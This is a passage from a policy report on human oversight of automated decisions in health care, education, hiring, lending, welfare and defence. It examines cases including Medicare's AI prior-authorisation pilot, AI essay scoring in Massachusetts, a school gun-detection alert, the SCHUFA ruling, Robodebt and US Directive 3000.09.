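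Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. But the company that makes the decision earns a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, withholds the company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and pays less to companies with low quality scores. The first penalty applies only if patients appeal, and the second is a reduction of only 5–10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A clinician may still judge each case honestly, but the payment scheme gives the company little reason to encourage approvals.

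The best-known figures on the effect of human review come from Texas. According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, EFF's lawsuit cites a Washington Post analysis in which 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, or 58%. This is strong evidence that human review changes outcomes, but it does not show whether the other 16 refusals were correct, or how many reversals resulted from new paperwork rather than a fresh judgement. Patients whose requests were approved only after human review also had to wait longer.

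EFF sued for the programme's records in March 2026 and published more than 800 further pages on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). Letters in these records show that CMS challenged four of the six companies in the first three months. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for its portal in Ohio, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. CMS questioned Virtix Health, in Washington, about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials.

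Most of these failures were administrative, so even a perfect clinical review of each denial could not have prevented them. Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. But a decision that never reaches the patient delays treatment and leaves the patient with nothing to appeal. CMS found the problems through systemic oversight, by looking at backlogs and complaints across the whole programme. It did not announce its findings, so patients and doctors learned of the warnings only through the lawsuit.

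The letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care. Cohen and Guariglia say that records released earlier include reports of patient harm, and Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, quotes doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous". Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. Patients there used to have the whole procedure within about two weeks, but now waited four to eight weeks for approval alone. EFF also reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, but calculating a denial rate would require the total number of requests.

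The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December. CMS also planned to exempt doctors whose requests are approved at least 90% of the time, which would leave reviewers with fewer and harder cases.

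### Oversight after launch

Hospitals seem to involve clinicians more before an AI tool is launched than afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continued clinician oversight after launch.

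Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, which is more than the finding supports. A study may omit any mention of a safety committee because it was about the tool's accuracy, or because it ended before routine monitoring began. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how it selected the studies or what it counted as formal. Twelve studies would also be a small sample of hospital AI. The finding is still worrying, because researchers who publish on a deployment presumably take more care than most, and a hospital with such a mechanism would have good reason to mention it.

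*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a National Health Service trust in England that studied cases where clinicians disagreed with its fracture-detection AI while it was in use. The trust turned what it learned into a checklist for later projects. Such a study is temporary, and a permanent arrangement would need staff and a budget.

Monitoring is also technically difficult because the correct answer is often not known until later. For sepsis, *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals typically wait days or weeks for a coded diagnosis or chart review to show whether an alert was right. In the meantime, they can track signals that do not depend on the diagnosis, such as how often the alert fires, how much patient data is missing and how quickly staff respond. A sudden doubling of alerts does not prove that the model has failed, but it is a reason to investigate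 before the diagnoses come in.

### Who answers for an error

If nobody is assigned to monitor an AI tool after launch, the clinician who last used it is the easiest person to blame. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, took the fairly strict view that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to spread responsibility more widely. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports on an AMA brief of November 2026 that assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of its development and use.

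The AMA has an obvious interest in this position, but its argument is sound, if limited. Suppose a model fails to flag a patient with sepsis. The developer may have trained it on unsuitable data, the hospital may have skipped local tests, or the doctor may have ignored clear symptoms because no alert appeared. The doctor controls only the last of these. If the doctor is held liable for all three, the developer and the hospital have less reason to prevent their own mistakes.

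Placing all responsibility on developers would also be a problem, because a developer cannot stop a hospital from using a tool on the wrong patients. The case for developer liability is strongest when no clinician reviews the output. AMA policy already holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance for it. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI in the Utah pilot.

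*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability from a clinician's professional accountability, a hospital's internal governance and a regulator's oversight. Agyei calls it an "accountability vacuum" when these responsibilities are unclear or nobody carries them out, even though law exists. Her examples include a risk algorithm that used cost as its measure and disadvantaged Black patients, which nobody could have seen from any one patient's score. She proposes that organisations name who is responsible at each stage, from design and purchase to monitoring and correction, and give patients a way to learn of errors and seek redress. Most of this would have to come from contracts and hospital policy, because her framework goes beyond what the law now requires.

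## What human oversight is required or proposed in education?

Education has fewer binding rules on human oversight than health care, and the clearest ones concern exams. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, requires a person to judge students' work. In the United States, states and school districts make most of the rules. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will cover most systems that can change the course of a pupil's education.

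| Use | Status under the EU AI Act | Examples of human checks now |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and placement | High-risk | In France, an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a university's decision on an applicant |
| Marking | High-risk | In England, a person must judge the work; some US states let software mark it and send part of it to people |
| Detecting cheating | High-risk if the system monitors students during tests | In England, exam boards should treat a detector's result as one piece of evidence |
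| Flagging pupils at risk | Not listed by name, though predicting failure may count as evaluating learning | In Baltimore County, Maryland, school safety staff confirm or cancel a weapon alert before calling the police |

Education ministries have mostly issued guidance. England's Department for Education lets teachers use generative AI for low-stakes marking, such as homework quizzes, provided they check the results. In July 2025 the US Department of Education told schools they could spend federal grants on AI, but that it should support teachers, not replace them. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics states that a machine can never take over ultimate responsibility from humans. None of these documents sets a minimum time for a human check. South Korea has gone further. Its AI Basic Act classifies AI used to evaluate school pupils as high-impact, so people must supervise it.

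### Admission and placement

Well before the AI Act, France had to decide how much human involvement university admissions require. Its national admissions system used fixed rules, with no machine learning, to allocate places on oversubscribed courses, and nobody reviewed the results. In 2017 the French data protection authority ordered the ministry to stop deciding by algorithm alone. Parcoursup replaced the system, and university committees now examine the applications, often with software that ranks them. The Constitutional Council confirmed in 2020 that the software cannot be the only basis for a decision, and that universities must publish their criteria and disclose how far they used an algorithm.

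A committee with several thousand applications may still read closely only those near the cut-off. If the software wrongly ranked an applicant far below the cut-off, that applicant would get no more human attention than under the old system.

### Who may mark an exam

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement in marking and that AI could introduce bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, adds that the regulator defines an assessor as "a person" and that the ban extends to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update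 to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

If the rule only bars AI from being the "sole" marker, an examiner could satisfy it on paper by glancing at an AI mark and approving it. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, reads the rule as also barring AI from being the primary marker, but calls the type and degree of human involvement needed "a key regulatory question". People could re-mark every script, re-mark a sample, or only monitor the statistics. Re-marking every script would remove most of the savings that make AI attractive, while someone who only monitors the statistics may never read an individual student's work.

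Ofqual is more open to AI that checks human marking. An examiner marks the script, the software marks it too, and a senior examiner reviews large differences between the two marks. Automation bias cannot affect the first examiner's mark, because the examiner gives it before seeing the software's. It could still affect the senior examiner, who sees both.

Appeals are another reason to keep people as the main markers. Students in England can challenge a mark and ask for a second human review. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). He also thought students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. A human examiner can answer by referring to the mark scheme, but a language model's explanation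 of a mark is no more reliable than its explanation of medical advice.

The industry replies that human marking is also imperfect. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites fatigue, inconsistency and "marker drift", in which examiners become stricter or more lenient over time. This is a fair objection to comparing AI with an ideal examiner, but it doesn't settle who should mark. Williamson notes that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI mark is valid, since software can reach a similar mark by rewarding the wrong features of an essay.

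### How people check automated marks

Several US states let software do most of the marking. In New Jersey, software alone scored about 90% of essays on two state exams last year, according to the education software company ClassCloud. For the state's new test, the contractor expects to send about 25% of responses to people.

Texas sends a response to human scorers if the software has low confidence in its own score or if the response has a "condition code", a label for responses that the software cannot score normally. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* evaluates this arrangement by comparing machine and human scores. The software did badly on the low-confidence responses, which suggests that the routing works, because people re-score those responses. The agency also checked a random sample of all responses, and every question met its standards. The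 sample is essential because a confidence filter cannot catch an essay that the software scores wrongly but confidently.

New Zealand concentrates human marking on scores near the pass mark. *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* describes a system that the New Zealand Qualifications Authority trialled in September 2025 and used for the national writing standard in May 2026, after commissioning two independent reviews. Examiners' time has the most effect near the pass mark because a one-point error there can turn a pass into a fail. But people would be less likely to check a good essay that the software gave almost no marks, because its score would be far from the pass mark.

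All these systems need human marks to learn from. New Hampshire went back to human scoring in 2024 because the software had not been trained on its new essay questions, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. The state planned to train the software on that year's human scores. A state that let its pool of experienced markers shrink would find it harder to do the same, and Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of AI marking.

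### The Massachusetts essays

In summer 2025 a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some of her pupils' scores on the state test did not match their essays. The state later confirmed that AI had wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and blamed a temporary technical problem. One essay's score rose from zero to six out of seven, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

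The error rate was 0.19%, or about one essay in 540. The state said the errors affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district, so the state seems to have understated the problem.

In Massachusetts, people re-read 10% of essays from grades 3 to 8 and score any essays that the software cannot, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. If the 10% sample was random and covered all 750,000 essays, readers would have seen roughly 140 of the wrong scores among 75,000 essays. These would hardly have changed the average agreement between people and software, because two competent markers often differ by a point anyway. Listing every essay on which the two scores differed by four points or more would have made such errors much easier to spot.

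Human markers surely misjudge more than one essay in 540, which supports the e-Assessment Association's argument. But a trained marker is unlikely to give zero to an essay worth six. The teacher could recognise the mistake because she knew her pupils' writing and could see both the essays and the scores. Teachers could not make this check if a state returned only the scores to schools.

### Accusations of cheating

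Ofqual told exam boards in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator was unlikely to comply with its rules. RM, which supplies exam software, concludes in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that this still appears to hold after the 2026 update. A board can therefore use software to watch candidates through their webcams, but needs people involved as well. In the EU, schools may not use AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

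Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards dealing with suspected AI-written coursework to use detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants", and to consider how often the tools are wrong. The note creates no new duties. The EU AI Act may not apply to these tools, because its entry on cheating covers monitoring students "during tests".

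A hypothetical example shows why a detector's result should not decide a case. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector flags 80% of these and 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 40 AI-written essays and 19 honest ones, so about a third of the accused students will be innocent. That share is higher where cheating is rarer and for groups whose work the detector wrongly flags more often, such as people writing in a second language.

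A teacher reviewing an essay flagged as AI-written is in a worse position than a radiologist, who can check an AI's finding against the head scan. The detector often gives only a percentage, which the teacher cannot verify by rereading the essay. The teacher needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts, work the student wrote under supervision, or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. If none of this supports the accusation, the percentage alone is a weak basis for punishment.

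These investigations take time from other work. Ofqual warns that moderators, who check that schools mark coursework consistently, could do the rest of their job less well if they concentrate on finding AI use. It suggests that boards consider replacing an assessment when no effective safeguard exists. Automated marking could make the problem worse. ETS, a US testing company, found that its scoring engine gave AI-generated essays higher marks than human raters did.

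### Pupils flagged as at risk

Software that predicts which pupils will drop out usually leaves every decision to staff, who still need a useful way to respond when a warning is correct. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a system that had given schools such predictions for nearly a decade. The system ranked pupils' risk accurately, but the researchers found little evidence that flagging pupils raised their chance of graduating.

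Weapon alerts leave much less time for judgement. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. School safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Other staff also receive alerts, but for information only.

On 20 October 2025, four Black teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School. One was holding a bag of crisps. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

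- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued an alert. According to the students' later lawsuit, the company's own human reviewers had missed the error and passed the alert on.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** Two school safety managers and a police official reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, he or she called the local precinct.
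- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The lawsuit alleges that officers with guns drawn ordered all four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no gun.

The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal missed the cancellation, The Banner reported. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Someone zooming in this way on a phone could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police who had already cleared the grounds.

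Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing that number, using the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training staff twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects, not race. The family disputes this finding. A system that does not use race can still make more errors for one group.

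After the incident, the district promised reminders and annual training, which work only if a frightened principal remembers the procedure during an alert. In *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), the students' lawyers propose more reliable changes. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers, and designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone overrode a cancellation. The last change would delay the police if the reviewers had wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun. Checking the status takes seconds and would have exposed the mistake at Kenwood, provided the caller mentioned the alert.

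People also have strong reasons to act on an alert even when they doubt it. Fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts have required a call to the police, but missing one real gun could lead to deaths. At Parkville High School, in the same county, a police supervisor ordered a search "out of an abundance of caution" after another alert in November 2025, and police then gave the all-clear.

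The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a ban on such systems in the county until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. Omnilert could argue that the officials' later mistakes caused the harm. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) quotes law professor Michele Gilman, who says those mistakes "don't necessarily erase" the company's own negligence. The students will have to prove a direct link between the product and what happened to them.

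### Time, training and authority

Surveys suggest that many teachers lack the preparation to overrule such tools. The research organisation RAND found that 48% of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. The figure was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones. In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, about three-quarters of those who had not used AI said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Training on how to use a chatbot may not teach teachers to recognise a wrong mark or a false accusation.

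Evidence on whether teachers have the time and authority to check AI is more indirect. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, US teachers who used AI every week estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. They could use that time to check AI output carefully, unless schools fill it with other work. Only 19% of teachers said their school had an AI policy. Without one, a teacher who disagrees with a detector or a risk score may have no written assurance that the school will back her decision.

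## What human oversight is required or proposed in hiring, lending, insurance and welfare?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are an automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The rule has applied since 2018, so it already covers many decisions for which the AI Act will not require a trained overseer until December 2027.

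An organisation can still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats the rule as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

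The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way around the prohibition. A bank could have an employee approve each of the computer's refusals and then claim that a person made the decision. The European Union paper on oversight lists as a flawed assumption the idea that having a human supervisor necessarily means there is no automated decision-making.

### SCHUFA and the lender's signature

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. One lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave OQ a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

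The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The last two were clearly met, because SCHUFA produced its scores automatically and a refusal of credit is significant enough. The dispute was over whether a score is a "decision" when a lender, rather than SCHUFA, refuses the loan. The court held that it is if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding behind this, that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

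The judges worried about a gap in protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to justify it under Article 22. The bank would have to answer for the refusal, but it might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

A loan officer's signature therefore doesn't exempt the score from Article 22. The article applies if the score makes the person ineligible in practice, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023). To keep the score from counting as the decision, the lender would need officers who consider other evidence and sometimes lend despite a poor score.

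The court did not say how often "sometimes" must be. If 1,000 people with poor scores apply and the officers approve 20, the 98% refusal rate suggests that the signature is a formality, but the officers may have read every applicant's payslips and agreed with the score. Records of what they read, and for how long, would be better evidence than the rate alone.

Under the judgment, if SCHUFA makes the decision, it has to offer human intervention, but its staff can only correct a score, not grant the loan. The CJEU did not decide whether a German law on credit scoring provides a valid exemption, and Michalsons notes that it sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide.

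### Pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a wider package, also called the Digital Omnibus but separate from the AI law already adopted. The proposed text listed when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It also widened the exception for contracts. At present, a lender relying on this exception must show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could have made the decision. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter whether an employee could have made it.

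AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, criticised the proposal as a move away from a general ban. The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, were also hesitant, and their first draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Later drafts took a middle course. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, restored the wording of the right, but its explanatory notes kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could also take it. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, also kept the right to human intervention after a decision. Under these drafts, a bank could more easily refuse a loan without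 involving a person, as long as someone was available if the applicant objected.

None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council had agreed its position the day before and that Parliament still had to settle its own before the two could negotiate.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

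The UK has already made a larger change through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D for decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, though strict limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

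These safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the phrase in March 2026. As Chambers summarises the ICO's position, involvement must be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Someone who hears an appeal a week later provides a safeguard, but the original decision still counts as automated.

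In recruitment, it matters when human review happens. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 100 applications, the recruiter is meaningfully involved in choosing whom to hire but not in the 900 rejections. Those rejections would probably count as automated decisions in their own right because, according to Wiggin, the ICO proposes a broad meaning of "decision".

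A&O Shearman report that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), also found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Under the new law, an employer that wrongly thinks a person is involved may fail to offer applicants the required safeguards.

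### US rules on hiring

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. Federal discrimination law applies to hiring whether a person or a program makes the decision, but does not require a person to be involved. State and city rules mostly require notice, testing or some recourse after a rejection.

| Rule | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law, enforced since July 2023 | A yearly bias audit of the tool and notice to candidates | No right to human review |
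| Illinois's employment law, in force since January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI, and a ban on discriminatory use | A discrimination complaint, but no right to human review |
| California's privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Notice and, in some cases, a chance to opt out | An appeal to a person, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out |
| Colorado's revised AI law, from 1 January 2027 | Notice | An explanation, correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |

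Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. It would also have offered an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the law in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It covers systems that materially influence important decisions in areas including employment, lending and insurance, and gives companies 30 days to explain an adverse result.

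The condition that review be commercially reasonable may matter most for the largest employers. A company that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that reconsidering them all would cost too much, even though its software has had the most chances to make mistakes. Review after the decision is also less useful in hiring than in lending, because an employer may have filled the job a month later, when a bank could still make a loan it had wrongly refused.

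One of California's two sets of rules, the civil rights regulations in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and requires employers to keep related records for four years. These regulations do not require human review, but employers can use evidence that they tested their tools for bias in their defence.

The state's privacy regulations come closer to European law. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as employment and lending. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is stricter than the ICO's test in one respect, because it specifies that the reviewer must consider more than the output. Employers can either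 provide review that meets this standard before the decision, or automate the decision and accept the duties of notice and recourse. An employer that automates can still avoid offering an opt-out for some hiring tools if it shows that they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. He says all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

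Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had argued about its scores. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. On the facts alleged, the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over whom the software had screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period.

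Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no recruiter read the application, but the software might have applied a condition the employer had set, such as a required licence. If Mobley wins, a provider could be liable for what its tool does even when the contract leaves the final decision to the customer. Providers would then have a financial reason to care whether their customers' recruiters check the tool's results.

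### Lending and insurance in the United States

Lenders have to explain a refusal, but no federal law gives the applicant a general right to have a person reconsider it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision, and a refused applicant can get the specific main reasons. If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute errors in it, which the credit agency must usually investigate within 30 days. The right to dispute errors helps someone whose file contains another person's debt, but it does less for someone whose data are correct and whose circumstances the model handles badly.

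California's privacy rules will add little human oversight in lending, since they exempt most of the personal data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law. Colorado's new law covers lending more directly.

US regulators also require systemic oversight of software that estimates home values for mortgage lending. Since October 2025, mortgage lenders that use such software must have controls that include testing random samples of the estimates, but a person does not have to approve each one. Testing a sample can show, for instance, that the software undervalues homes in one district.

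Insurance regulation follows the same approach, except for medical denials, for which several states require a clinician. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, issued a model bulletin in December 2023 that roughly half the states have adopted. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI, with controls that reflect the possible harm to customers and the extent of human involvement in final decisions. Colorado also requires life, car and health insurers to govern their use of outside data and algorithms to prevent unfair discrimination by race. None of these rules gives a driver who thinks an algorithm has set her premium too high the right to a human decision, so she has to rely on the regulator to notice a pattern.

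### Trading, where nobody reviews each decision

An automated share-trading program may send thousands of orders a second, so people cannot approve each one. Regulators instead require automatic limits, people who monitor the system, and a way to stop it.

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must block orders that exceed set limits on price, value or volume. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem, and firms must have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. US brokers must also block orders that exceed credit limits or appear to be mistakes. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%.

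The losses of Knight Capital, a US broker, show why the limits have to be automatic. On 1 August 2012 Knight put new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one, where an old program began sending unwanted orders. The firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. Once trading began, engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made it worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. A hard limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the trading without anyone having to work out what was wrong.

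This approach suits trading because a fault soon shows up as a financial loss, and the firm bears much of the loss. An employer whose software wrongly rejects good applicants also loses out, but nothing alerts it to the mistake, and most of the harm falls on people it never meets. Automatic limits could still help. For instance, an employer could set a hiring tool to pause whenever the rejection rate for one group jumps.

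### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks from welfare decisions without putting adequate limits or monitoring in their place. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and did not use AI. The government compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records, and demanded repayment where the two did not seem to match.

The comparison was faulty because Australia calculates these benefits every two weeks, but the system divided annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, as if each person's income stayed the same all year. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits and to owe money.

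Before the scheme, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers looked at about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the computer wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system used the average. At its height it sent about 20,000 letters a week. It could also count the same earnings twice if an employer's name appeared differently in the two sets of records, a mistake that an officer reading the file could easily spot.

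People could appeal their debts, and some won. From March 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, where a loss would have set a precedent, and kept using the method on everyone else. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. An appeal can correct a decision for the person who brings it, but someone also has to be responsible for checking whether successful appeals point to a common fault.

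In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives. In its July 2023 report, it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It estimated that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had saved A$406 million but cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

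The commission recommended that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review, and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. Putting an official back at the end of the process would not have been enough, because an officer who approved each averaged debt without asking for payroll records would have approved the same unlawful demands.

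## What human oversight is required or proposed in defence, policing and border control?

The EU AI Act does not cover military uses, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each country sets its own rules. The best-known policy is a US directive that requires human judgement over the use of force but still allows weapons that choose their own targets. Police and border agencies mostly let software flag a person but require an officer to confirm the result before acting on it.

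### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive replaced a 2012 policy.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each strike, and the human judgement can come earlier. For example, a commander who judges that a valley contains enemy tanks and few civilians could send drones there for two hours to destroy the tanks, without anyone approving each attack. The drones must keep to the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must break off or ask an operator.

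An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon has a human on the loop, meaning that a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop because it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "all tanks of this model" is too general to count as a selection.

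Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military can use them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that misbehaves.

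The directive exempts four kinds of system from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles and not at people
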